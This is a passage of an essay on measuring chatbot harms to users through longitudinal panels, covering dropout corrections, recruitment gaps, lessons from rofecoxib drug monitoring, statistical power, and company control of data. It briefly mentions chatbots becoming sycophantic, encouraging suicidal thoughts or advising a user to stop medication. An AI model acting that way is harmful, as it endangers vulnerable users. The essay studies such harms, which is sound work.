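The usual remedy is to give more weight to participants who return and resemble the people who left. Each returning participant's weight is one divided by the probability that someone like them would return.

Suppose 50 of Harbour's members are heavy users at the start and 150 are light users. In the final wave, 20 of the heavy users and 120 of the light users answer, and six people in each group report the harm. The unweighted rate is 12 in 140, or 8.6 percent. Since 40 percent of heavy users and 80 percent of light users answered, each heavy user who answered should count as 2.5 people and each light user as 1.25. The weighted rate is 11.3 percent.

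Weighting works if the 30 missing heavy users resemble the 20 who answered, 30 percent of whom reported harm. If the harm itself drove people away and 60 percent of the missing heavy users had suffered it, the true rate would be nearly 16 percent, and weighting would have corrected less than half of the error. Kirk and colleagues repeated their main analyses with similar weights and got much the same results, which is some reassurance but can't rule out dropout caused by the harm itself.

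Deng and colleagues warn that weighting on age, sex and other demographic details is unlikely to be enough by itself, although surveys often rely on them. For an AI panel, hours of use, topics of conversation and loneliness in the first wave are probably more informative. Very large weights are also a problem, because a handful of people can then determine the result.

Some researchers instead fill in the missing answers. The crudest way is to repeat a person's last answer, which Deng and colleagues say can introduce substantial bias. This would be especially bad for studying gradual change, because it assumes that Dana stopped changing in the week she stopped answering. Multiple imputation is more careful, filling each gap several times with different plausible values so that the final margin of error reflects the guesswork. The standard version still assumes that people with similar records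 had similar outcomes.

### Selection correction

Zhang and colleagues used the Heckman correction, which tries to account for unrecorded differences between leavers and returners. They first used everyone's first-wave answers to estimate how likely each person was to return. From that estimate they calculated a correction term, which is larger for people who returned despite being unlikely to, and added it to their equations for well-being. If unlikely returners have unusual outcomes, the term should account for some of the difference.

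For this to work well, the researchers need a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection to the outcome. Their best candidate was the number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific. The odds of returning doubled with each standard deviation increase in that number. It might still be linked to whether a chatbot damages someone's well-being, though not obviously, since people who do hundreds of paid surveys may spend more time at home alone than most.

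The method also requires assumptions about how the unrecorded reasons for returning relate to the unrecorded causes of the outcome. Deng and colleagues say these assumptions are typically strong and impossible to test with the panel's own data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction cannot eliminate bias from unobserved factors. Because their effect is so small and 63 percent of the sample dropped out, I would treat the result as a reason to run a better panel rather than as an estimate of the harm.

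### Refreshment samples

The most informative remedy is a refreshment sample, a new random sample of people who answer the same questions at the same time as a later wave of the panel.

Suppose 140 of the Harbour panel's 200 members answer the final wave, and 14 of them have lost touch with friends. The organisers then question a random sample of other people who started using Harbour twelve weeks ago, and find that 16 percent have lost touch. If the panel resembled those people at the start, about 32 of its 200 members should have lost touch. Only 14 of those who stayed have, so about 18 of the 60 who left must have too. That is about 30 percent, three times the 10 percent rate among those who stayed.

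The calculation is only as accurate as the new sample. If that sample has a hundred people, the 16 percent has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the number of affected leavers could be from about 4 to 32. Deng and colleagues tested the method on simulated panels of 10,000 people with refreshment samples of 5,000.

Even a perfect refreshment sample shows only how many leavers had lost touch by the final wave, not whether they were the ones who already had few friends in the first. In a panel with two waves and a yes-or-no question, people fall into eight groups, by their first answer, their second answer and whether they stay. The data supply only seven equations for the sizes of those eight groups, so the analyst has to add an assumption. The usual assumption is that the first and second answers each affect the chance of staying separately, and that no combination of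 answers has an additional effect.

When that assumption held in the simulations, the refreshment method recovered the true values almost exactly. A standard analysis that assumed data were missing at random did badly. For one quantity with a true value of 0.3, its estimates averaged 0.54, and none of its 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 500 runs. But when Deng and colleagues made dropout depend on the combination of answers, the refreshment method was also inaccurate, averaging 0.14 for the same quantity.

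Researchers studying harm have good reason to expect dropout to depend on the combination of a person's starting situation and later situation. Someone who was isolated all along might keep answering questions, while someone who began with many friends and lost them might drop out. Deng and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis under a range of assumptions about how strong this combined effect is, and checking whether the conclusion holds.

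Organisers also have to choose newcomers more carefully for an AI panel than for a household survey. People who first opened Harbour yesterday can't usefully be compared with members in week twelve. A random sample of current users would be better, but it would leave out people who quit after a bad experience. The organisers need a list of everyone who started twelve weeks ago, including those who have stopped. Even then, some of the worst affected will decline to take part.

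### People who never join

Researchers usually measure retention from enrollment, so the figures leave out everyone lost before that. Jain and colleagues, who replayed students' chat histories to test for sycophancy, give an unusually complete account of their recruitment.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Completed the screening survey | over 500 |
| Received an invitation | 80 |
| Consented | 50 |
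| Received the final survey, after two withdrew and two never used the chatbot | 46 |
| Completed the final survey | 44 |
| Passed its attention checks and entered the analysis | 38 |

The study kept 76 percent of the people who consented, but fewer than 8 percent of those screened. Most of that reduction was deliberate, because the researchers wanted people who had used a language model on at least four days in the past week, for at least 15 minutes a day, mainly in English and not just for coding. They also balanced their invitations by gender and politics, which made the sample more varied than first-come, first-served recruitment would have.

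This selection barely weakens the finding that a real history can make a model more sycophantic, because a few dozen histories are enough to show that it happens. It matters more for the size of the effect, since there is no reason to expect the average for 38 American students to hold for retired people or for someone who uses a chatbot mainly for company.

Paid online panels have similar gaps. Kirk and colleagues matched their British sample to the census on age, gender and race, but such a sample can still contain too few vulnerable people. Only 4 percent of their participants, or about 80 people, had been using AI for companionship or emotional support every day. Before the trial began, the researchers also excluded anyone who failed attention and engagement checks. Such checks remove careless respondents and bots, but probably also some people who are exhausted, distressed or unwell.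 The researchers point out that they studied a general population, and that reports of mental health crises suggest a more direct route to harm for vulnerable users.

Zhang and colleagues sought committed users, and half of their sample had used Character.AI for more than a year. Because they required more than a month of use, they would have missed anyone who had a bad first two weeks and left.

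None of the four studies in the earlier table included anyone under 18. Zhang and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. An adult panel reveals little about them, since a 15-year-old has different friendships from an adult, less privacy at home and less experience of being flattered.

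The heaviest users are missing as well. The busiest of the 38 students sent 277 queries in two weeks, which is very few compared with the chat logs of people who had been through delusional spirals. People who talk to a chatbot all day are unlikely to sign up for a research website, and those who do might not want to use a study chatbot as well. Harbour's organisers could partly solve this by recruiting more heavy users than their share of the population, then giving each one less weight when calculating overall rates. Recruiting people in an acute crisis is much harder to justify, so case reports and company logs will remain the main evidence about them.

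### Being questioned and being recorded

A fortnightly questionnaire about friendship may remind Dana that she hasn't seen anyone lately and prompt her to call someone. This is panel conditioning, a change in people's behaviour or answers caused by repeated questioning. Dana's answers can also change when her behaviour doesn't. She may learn that reporting a problem brings up five more questions, and start reporting fewer problems.

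Some features of the British trial may have had such effects. Asking people every Friday whether they were sad to stop may have suggested that sadness was normal. But conditioning should build up from week to week, so it is unlikely to explain a rise in sadness that came mostly at the end. Participants also received weekly educational material related to their assigned topics, such as emotional well-being. This was a sensible protection, but it may have made the trial slightly safer than ordinary use, where people aren't sent such material.

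Conditioning distorts a comparison between randomly assigned groups less than it distorts a simple trend, such as members growing lonelier over twelve weeks, because both groups answer the same questions. A refreshment sample of new people can help here too, since they have not spent three months answering questionnaires. But if their answers differ from the panel's, the cause could be either conditioning or dropout, and the organisers would have to separate the two.

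For a cleaner test, the organisers could randomly assign half the members to receive the full questionnaire every fortnight and the other half to receive it only in the first and last waves. A difference between the halves in the last wave would show the effect of the repeated questioning, provided the extra questionnaires had not also made more people drop out. But with only a hundred people in each half, the test would be about as insensitive as the Replika trial, so it could miss conditioning large enough to hide a real effect.

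Excitement about a new tool, or belief in it, can also distort early results. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists these novelty and placebo effects among the reasons for long studies. For Harbour, a fall in satisfaction between weeks one and four might just be the novelty wearing off.

The prospect of being recorded deters some people from joining a study. Hwang and colleagues paid 303 users of Replika and Character.AI $5 for a survey and offered another $15 for their chat histories. Only 167 (55 percent) shared them. Some of the others may have found the export tedious, but many presumably had conversations they did not want a researcher to read, and those conversations would be the most interesting to researchers running a panel.

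People who agree to take part may still censor themselves. Jain and colleagues let their students delete any exchange from the record, and six students deleted 14 of roughly 3,400 queries. These deletions may understate self-censorship, because students could also have taken embarrassing questions to their usual chatbot, where no researcher would see them. A panel that records the product people already use makes this less convenient, though a member can always open another app.

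### An assigned chatbot and one's own

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by supplying the chatbot and setting the schedule. Fang and colleagues, for example, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Assigned use is easy to record and seems to help with retention, but it may not produce the kind of relationship that people form on their own initiative.

Hwang and colleagues tested this directly. They invited people who already had a companion on Replika or Character.AI to talk once a week for four weeks to Study Bot, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Study Bot had no name or personality beyond an instruction to act as a companion and listen, but it received the earlier conversations as context. After each session, participants rated Study Bot on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companion.

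The researchers conclude that views of Study Bot moved closer to views of people's own companions from the third week, but their week-by-week comparisons suggest the pattern was less clear-cut.

| Session | People who completed it | Measures on which Study Bot and own companion differed significantly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 8 of 22 |
| 2 | 95 | 18 of 22 |
| 3 | 91 | 16 of 22 |
| 4 | 84 | 9 of 22 |

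The two were about as similar in the first session as in the fourth. People seem to have brought habits from their own companion to the new chatbot, been disappointed in the second week, and then recovered. Their ratings of their own companion also predicted their ratings of Study Bot throughout, which fits this explanation.

Dropout may account for part of the recovery. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that less engaged participants were more likely to leave, so the later averages increasingly came from people who liked the chatbot. They also fitted curves to the ratings and estimate that most of the converging measures would match fully after two to four more sessions. That is a bold forecast from four sessions, especially since extending a curve of this shape further would imply that people prefer Study Bot to their own companion.

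In the fourth session, people still differed on important measures. They felt a less intense relationship with Study Bot (by 0.81 points), disclosed less deeply to it, and expected less distress if they lost access to it. Ratings of attachment, engagement and how much the chatbot occupied people's thoughts no longer differed significantly, but with 84 people left, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

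Assigning people to use a chatbot therefore seems adequate for studying how they perceive it, but may underestimate the strongest bonds. A panel concerned with dependence should recruit people who already use Harbour and let them keep using it as usual. The first wave should also ask about any other chatbots they use, because a member who spends every evening with a Replika companion may already have habits that Harbour did not cause.

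## What does drug safety monitoring teach, and how rare a harm can a panel catch?

Drug regulators have decades of experience with harms that are discovered only after a product reaches ordinary users. A company tests a new medicine on a few thousand people before approval. Then millions take it, often for longer than the trials lasted and alongside other medicines. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 4 percent of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious side effects that those trials missed. The painkiller rofecoxib is an especially useful example because researchers have tried several monitoring methods on it.

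### Rofecoxib

Merck sold rofecoxib (Vioxx) to treat arthritis and other pain with fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers caused. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999. By then about 5,000 trial patients had taken it without any sign of extra heart attacks or strokes, according to *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.* (2004), an FDA official's testimony to the US Senate.

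A drug trial with 5,000 people can miss a harm that is too rare to show up in a group that size, or that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. It can also miss a harm that depends on a combination few trial patients have. If one patient in 20 takes a certain blood-pressure drug, and one in 50 has an unrelated kidney disease, only about five patients in 5,000 will have both.

Rofecoxib's harm was not especially rare, but it was hard to detect because older people also have heart attacks without the drug. If the 5,000 patients had each taken rofecoxib for six weeks, about nine would have had a heart attack, stroke or similar event at the rates Merck measured in a later trial, compared with four or five if they had taken a placebo. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

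After approval, Merck ran the VIGOR trial, which compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5 percent of the rofecoxib group and 0.1 percent of the naproxen group, and the FDA had this result in June 2000 (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, 2018). VIGOR had no placebo group, because that would have left patients in pain, so the result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The initial interpretation was that naproxen protected the heart.

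Naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks for that to be the whole explanation. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) later combined the observational studies of naproxen and found a reduction of about 14 percent. A panel that compares only two chatbots could likewise leave doubt about which one caused a difference.

The FDA added heart warnings to rofecoxib's label in April 2002, but sales continued. The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial testing whether the drug prevents growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports 46 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events among 1,287 patients on rofecoxib and 26 among 1,299 on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had used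 it.

Estimates of the harm vary widely. The FDA scientist David Graham told the Senate that the drug had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, and called this estimate extremely conservative (Graham, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, 2004). Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest a worldwide figure of up to 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events. But they reached that figure by applying the excess rate from a trial with up to three years of daily treatment to all 80 million users, including people who took only a few tablets.

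Rofecoxib probably began to raise cardiovascular risk sooner than its reputation as a delayed harm suggests. That reputation comes from Bresalier and colleagues, who found that the two groups in their trial had similar rates of cardiovascular events for the first 18 months. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found that the relative risk changed little over time and that the data fit an early increase. In British health records, Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a higher risk among people who had taken the drug continuously for more than three months. With so few events in the early months, a steady doubling of risk can look like no effect. Similarly, if Harbour's organisers first detect growing isolation in week ten, it may have begun in week two.

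Earlier detection might not have led to an earlier withdrawal. By the end of 2000, the combined randomised trials showed that patients taking rofecoxib had 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack, and *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* concludes that the drug should have been withdrawn several years earlier than it was. Kweder defended the FDA by arguing that observational studies disagreed and that long placebo-controlled trials offered the best chance of an answer. The point about observational studies is fair, but it doesn't explain why nobody pooled the trial results as they came in.

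### Spontaneous reports

A spontaneous report is an account of suspected harm that a patient, relative or professional sends in on their own initiative. Britain collects these through its Yellow Card scheme. The method is cheap, covers everyone who takes a drug, and can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for. However, a harm is reported only if someone suspects the drug and takes the trouble to report it.

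Most adverse drug reactions are never reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with the cases researchers found by searching intensively. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions went unreported. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85 percent. Even toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel off, often goes unreported. Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4 percent of 674 episodes, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

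Regulators can't correct for under-reporting by multiplying the reports by a fixed number. In the middle half of the 37 studies, between 82 and 98 percent of reactions went unreported, so 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 reactions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research that linked under-reporting to what health professionals know and believe about reporting.

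Doctors can easily attribute a 70-year-old's heart attack to age, and few seem to have blamed rofecoxib. Patadia and colleagues searched VigiBase, the World Health Organization's international collection of reports. The first report they found of an acute heart attack in a rofecoxib user dated from late 2003, and the reports did not pass the threshold for a signal until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug's withdrawal. Their listed search terms omit plain "myocardial infarction", so earlier reports may exist under that name. Still, 93 percent of the 2,422 reports described heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported only afterwards.

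Reports about chatbots are likely to have similar problems. Allan Brooks wrote to OpenAI only after he had stopped believing in his formula, and Dana may never connect Harbour with seeing her friends less. Publicity about lawsuits could also prompt many people to report old cases at once, which would look like a surge in new ones.

To find signals among thousands of reports, regulators look for a condition that makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, introduced a simple measure of this:

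*proportional reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the condition ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it*

Suppose a regulator collects reports about Harbour and its competitors.

| | Severe sleep loss | Anything else | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| Other chatbots | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

Sleep loss makes up 6 percent of Harbour's reports and 2 percent of the others', a ratio of 3. To call something a signal, Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 (roughly, a difference that chance would rarely produce). Sleep loss qualifies, with a chi-squared of about 15.

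The ratio shows what to investigate but doesn't measure risk. When Evans and colleagues applied it to 15 new drugs, they found 481 signals. Of these, 70 percent were known side effects, 13 percent were probably due to the patient's illness, and 17 percent needed further investigation. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) built the same ratio into its database and cautiously called the results "signals of disproportionate reporting".

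Because the calculation uses only reports, unrelated complaints can hide a signal. If a news story prompts another 400 people to report Harbour for flattery, sleep loss falls to 2 percent of reports (12 of 600). The ratio drops to 1 and the signal disappears, although the same 12 people are still losing sleep.

### Cohort event monitoring

Cohort event monitoring is the closest medical counterpart to a longitudinal field panel. Researchers list people who start a new drug, follow them for months, and record every health event, whether or not anyone suspects the drug caused it. They would record a broken leg, for example, because the drug might have made the patient dizzy. Since they know how many people they are following, they can calculate the rate of each event.

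Researchers in Britain, New Zealand and Japan have used versions of this method, according to *Event Monitoring and Evaluation by Community Pharmacists in Japan*. In the Japanese version, pharmacists ask the questions. In *Comparative Short-Term Clinical Events Associated with Molnupiravir and Ensitrelvir for COVID-19*, a recent study of two antiviral drugs, pharmacists had to write "no events" when nothing had happened. Panel organisers should copy this, because otherwise a blank answer from Dana could mean that nothing happened that fortnight or that she skipped the question.

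In the British version, researchers find patients through dispensed prescriptions and send questionnaires to their doctors. A patient too ill or embarrassed to fill in a form can therefore stay in the data if the doctor replies. Harbour's organisers could get some of the same benefit by asking each member at the start to name a friend or relative whom they may contact later.

British researchers used this method on rofecoxib. *Comparison of the incidence rates of thromboembolic events* (2003) followed people who started the drug between July and November 1999 and compared them with earlier users of another painkiller, meloxicam. The percentages in the study imply about 15,000 rofecoxib patients and 19,000 meloxicam patients. Over nine months, doctors reported 21 heart-related clotting events with rofecoxib and 19 with meloxicam. After adjustment for age and sex, the rofecoxib rate was 1.38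 times as high, with a 95 percent interval from 0.71 to 2.67.

The study concludes that there was no difference in heart-related events, but its data were also compatible with a doubling of the risk. It found that the rate of strokes and related events was 1.68 times as high with rofecoxib as with meloxicam, which was a useful warning. The comparison is imperfect because the meloxicam patients had started treatment more than two years earlier. The results also came late, four years after the rofecoxib prescriptions. *Event Monitoring and Evaluation by Community Pharmacists in Japan* describes event monitoring as a good source of hypotheses, but one with known limits for testing them.

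Routine health records could have given an earlier warning. Patadia and colleagues analysed the records of 30 million people in four European countries and found a strong signal for heart attacks in the third quarter of 2000, about four years before the one in VigiBase. The apparent risk was 4.5 times normal at first and later settled at around twice normal, so the early estimate was probably too high. They did not adjust for other differences between users and non-users, and they acknowledge that access to fresh records could have taken six months to a year. They also knew in advance which drug and which harm to look for, whereas researchers in 2000 would have had to find this pair among thousands.

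### Studies that regulators require

In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew rofecoxib, Congress gave the FDA more power to order safety studies of drugs already on sale. Companies often finish these studies late. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* counts 1,636 required studies that were open in September 2024. Seventy percent were on schedule, but more than half of those had not started and were not yet due to start.

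Six years after the FDA ordered studies in 2018, companies had fulfilled 35 percent of these requirements and were behind schedule on 24 percent. The FDA had dropped another 20 percent, in some cases because a study was no longer feasible. Among all open studies, about a quarter of those ordered for safety reasons were off schedule, compared with 41 percent of those in children. The FDA measures delay against the original timetable, so these figures include some studies that were late for good reasons, such as trouble finding participants.

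Most old requirements do get resolved eventually. The FDA's *Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* covers the studies that were outstanding in September 2007, which by coincidence also numbered 1,636. By the end of 2024, 98 percent were closed, though about a quarter of those at the FDA's main drug centre had closed because the FDA released the company from its obligation.

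Cancer drugs that regulators approve early on limited evidence have a worse record on follow-up. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* found that 61 percent of the follow-up obligations set by the EMA, and 40 percent of those set by the FDA, were late or behind schedule. It suggests that companies have little to lose by delaying once a product is on sale. Delays would matter even more for AI, since a company that took six years to finish a study of Harbour would report on a version no longer in use.

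### How rare a harm can a panel catch?

A panel's size limits the harms its organisers can expect to see. If a harm strikes a share *p* of users during the study, and the panel has *n* members:

*chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a harm affects one user in 1,000, each panel member has a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding it. The chance that all 2,000 members of a panel avoid it is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14 percent, so the organisers have an 86 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

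| Panel size | Harm strikes 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 2,000 | over 99% | 86% | 18% |
| 20,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

These figures assume that nobody drops out, that members are as vulnerable as other users, and that the organisers recognise every case. A real panel will usually do worse, but it can do better if the organisers know who is at risk. If the harm affects one in 100 very heavy users, a panel of 300 such people has a 95 percent chance of including a case.

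If the organisers see no cases of a harm, they can use the rule of three to estimate how common it could still be. The upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of members. If the true rate were at that limit, the chance of seeing no cases would be 5 percent. For 2,000 members the limit is 0.15 percent, which is also OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning. In a product with ten million users, 15,000 people could therefore come to harm even though the panel saw no cases. If only 1,400 members finish, the limit rises to 0.21 percent.

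A panel needs far more people to show that a product has made an existing problem more common. The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is:

*people needed in each group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the rates in the two groups. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80 percent chance (called power) of detecting a real one.

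| Rate in one group | Rate in the other | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 0.5% | 1% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

With a hundred members in each half, the Harbour panel is too small to detect even the harm in the first row. The last row helps explain the British result for rofecoxib. About 0.1 percent of the meloxicam patients had a heart-related event, so groups of 15,000 and 19,000 had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

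APPROVe found a near-doubling of risk with only 2,586 patients, partly because it followed them for up to three years and counted strokes as well as heart attacks. Detection depends mostly on the number of events. If a harm occurs at a steady rate, following people for four times as long is roughly as good as recruiting four times as many. But a twelve-week panel of any size will miss a harm that takes six months to develop.

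Panels are much better at detecting gradual changes that affect many people. Every member's loneliness score adds information, whereas hardly anyone has a psychotic episode. Researchers need about 390 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in such a score, and repeated measurements can reduce that number. Zhao and colleagues could therefore find a small effect on loneliness with 625 people, which is too few to usefully estimate how often chatbots contribute to suicide.

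### One case does not show a cause

Suppose one member of a 2,000-person panel has a psychotic episode in week eight. If one person in 1,000 would have had an episode during the panel's twelve weeks anyway, there was an 86 percent chance of at least one case even if Harbour were harmless. Two or three cases would not be surprising either.

The transcript may still help settle whether Harbour caused the harm. If Harbour told the member to stop taking antipsychotic medication, and the member stopped the next day and relapsed, few people would call that a coincidence. More often the organisers would find weeks of vague encouragement and would need a comparison group. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for new researchers, warns that users and non-users of a drug may differ in other ways, such as their health.

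One way to deal with those differences is to compare people with themselves. Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied patients who had had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, and compared the three months before the event with earlier periods for the same patient. Patients had been using rofecoxib in 42 percent of the periods just before an event and 29 percent of the earlier ones. This case-crossover design produced a signal two years after the drug's launch, a year sooner than a comparison between different patients. Harbour's organisers could likewise compare a member's use in the fortnight before a crisis with that member's use in earlier fortnights.

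The approach removes the effect of anything that stays the same, such as a person's sex or family history. But use of a new drug tends to rise after launch, so a later period is more likely to include a prescription whatever the drug does. This may have inflated the early result, since the estimated risk was nearly four times normal after two years but 1.83 times normal over the whole period. Rising use of a new chatbot would create the same bias.

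An illness can also begin before the exposure that seems to cause it. A patient may take a painkiller for an ache that is the first sign of a heart attack, so the drug appears to cause the attack. Late nights with Harbour could likewise be an early symptom of a member's episode.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Rofecoxib tablets had the same active ingredient in 2004 as in 1999, so researchers could combine five years of evidence. Harbour's maker may replace the model several times a year without telling anyone. If it replaces the model every four weeks during a twelve-week panel, each version accounts for only a third of the use. Finding no cases of harm with one version would then rule out only rates above about 0.45 percent, instead of 0.15 percent if the model had stayed the same throughout.

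A chatbot also adapts to each user, whereas two patients on 25 milligrams of rofecoxib take the same substance. Pooling data across users can therefore hide a harm that appears only with certain histories. Drug interactions pose a similar problem in medicine, but a doctor can at least list a patient's other drugs, while nobody has a list of the histories that make a chatbot dangerous.

AI monitoring also lacks an agreed definition of an event. Heart attacks have diagnostic codes, but Patadia and colleagues still needed clinical experts to reconcile the codes in different countries' databases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tries to give AI something comparable by requiring investigators to specify what they are counting and out of what total. Its example is the number of conversations per calendar year in which US users seek support over suicidal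 thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

This is a big improvement on counting "incidents", but it measures what the chatbot did, not what happened to the user. The rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people were affected. If 100 people have 10,000 conversations and 20 go badly, the rate is 0.2 percent whether those 20 involve one person or 20. A panel can report both the rate and the number of people affected because it records who had each conversation.

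The last difficulty is that chatbots aren't prescribed, so there is no central list of users and no record of how much each person should be using. But a prescription is a crude record of exposure, because it shows what a pharmacist supplied and not whether the patient took it. In the British rofecoxib data, some prescriptions had no usable duration, and Moslemzadeh and colleagues had to assume 28 days. A chat log is far more detailed, since it contains every word the user received and the time it arrived.

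This is a good reply about exposure. But the European health records were useful because they contained both the prescriptions and the heart attacks, whereas chat logs contain almost no outcomes. A panel can supply outcomes, but only for the people who agree to join.

### Proposals for AI

Several groups have proposed drug-style monitoring for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that governments collect reports of harm from developers and users, and cites the reporting systems for drugs and vaccines as precedents. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling individual users' reports to evaluate systems after release.

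For very rare harms, such reporting is more promising than any panel. Suppose Harbour has ten million users and contributes to the deaths of one in 100,000, or 100 people. Even if 94 percent of those deaths went unreported, a regulator would receive about six reports, above the minimum of three for a signal. A 2,000-person panel would have a 2 percent chance of including at least one such death.

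*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes continuous monitoring with separate baselines for different user groups, because long sessions might reflect healthy interest in adults but dependency in teenagers. It also proposes escalating findings by severity, so that one very serious incident could trigger action when many trivial ones would not. Both ideas seem sensible. But the paper also predicts that this monitoring will reveal people replacing friends with chatbots or losing skills, which usage data alone can't show.

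The practical obstacle is that different organisations hold the different kinds of data. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers monitor changes in the system, while adopting organisations monitor users' safety and patterns of use. Its long-term goal is to include health outcomes, but it notes that separately held data may prevent this. Until those records can be linked, a panel could ask its members for permission to see both their chats and their medical records.

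## Who should recruit the panel and control its data?

The company that makes the chatbot is the obvious candidate to organise a panel that links people's chats to their medical records, since it already has the users, the model and the logs, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Recruitment independence is the degree to which the company has no say in who joins the panel, what the organisers measure and what they publish. It can be partial because different people may pay for the panel, draw the sample, supply the model, hold the conversations, choose the outcomes and decide what to publish.

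### Where bias can enter

Suppose Harbour's maker draws the sample and invites only people who have given the app a good rating. Two-thirds of users have done so, and 5 percent of those users have lost touch with friends, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The rate among all users is 10 percent, but the rate in the panel will be about 5 percent even if every member answers honestly. A marketing department could produce much the same panel by accident if it invited customers who had offered to give feedback.

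The maker can also give the panel's accounts a different version from the public one, which might have a larger model, stricter safety filters or an unreleased memory system. Outsiders can check for this by opening ordinary accounts, sending the same questions from both kinds of account and comparing the answers. Having members keep using their own accounts, without the company ever learning who they are, is simpler.

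Whoever holds the conversations decides what other researchers can read. If Harbour's maker collects the chats and passes them on, the organisers can't tell whether the worst ones are missing. To check, they could ask twenty panel members for their own copies and compare these with what the company delivered.

A company that wants to show that Harbour is harmless needs to find no difference between two groups, whereas a company that wants to show that a drug works needs to find one. The easiest way to find no difference is to pay for a small, short panel and ask about something that rarely changes. A panel with a hundred people in each group would miss a doubling in the rate of a harm from 5 to 10 percent about three times in four.

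Whoever controls publication can undo good work at every other stage. Suppose Harbour harms people, and the company runs four panels, each with an 80 percent chance of detecting the harm. There is a 59 percent chance that at least one panel will miss it, and the company could then publish only that panel's results.

### How existing studies divided the work

Researchers have already tried several arrangements. OpenAI collaborated with MIT, Google DeepMind ran its own study, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Oxford, and a university-led team gave students a chatbot built on OpenAI's public programming interface. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, 2026) describes a test by a company, Spring Health, of its own prototype. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes a standing organisation, the Forum for Real-World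 AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), which would test commercial systems for paying sponsors.

| Study | Who recruited | Model | Who collected the conversations | Where the authors work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | OpenAI and MIT, through CloudResearch | ChatGPT, on accounts that OpenAI supplied | OpenAI | MIT (seven) and OpenAI (four) |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Google DeepMind, through Prolific | The company's research chatbot | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind (all nine) |
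| Kirk and colleagues | The researchers, through Prolific | Llama, which the researchers altered and hosted | The researchers | Mainly Oxford and the AI Security Institute |
| Jain and colleagues | The researchers, from American colleges | GPT 4.1 Mini, through OpenAI's interface | The researchers | University-led team |
| Graupensperger | Spring Health, through dscout | The company's prototype | Spring Health | Spring Health (all eight) |
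| Schwartz and Waters (a plan) | FRAME, sometimes with sponsors | Commercial systems | FRAME | Civitaas Insights and Virginia State University |

Even the studies that companies ran alone used an outside recruitment website, so using one is a weak sign of independence. The researchers still decide who is eligible and whose data count. Google DeepMind excluded 82 people for skipping too many questions or giving suspiciously uniform answers, and it chose the cut-offs after inspecting the personal summaries its software had written from those answers. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, 2,539 people enrolled and 981 completed the study. The rules excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row or averaged fewer than ten messages a session. These rules make sense in a study of daily use, but they would also remove someone who stopped because the chatbot was making them feel worse.

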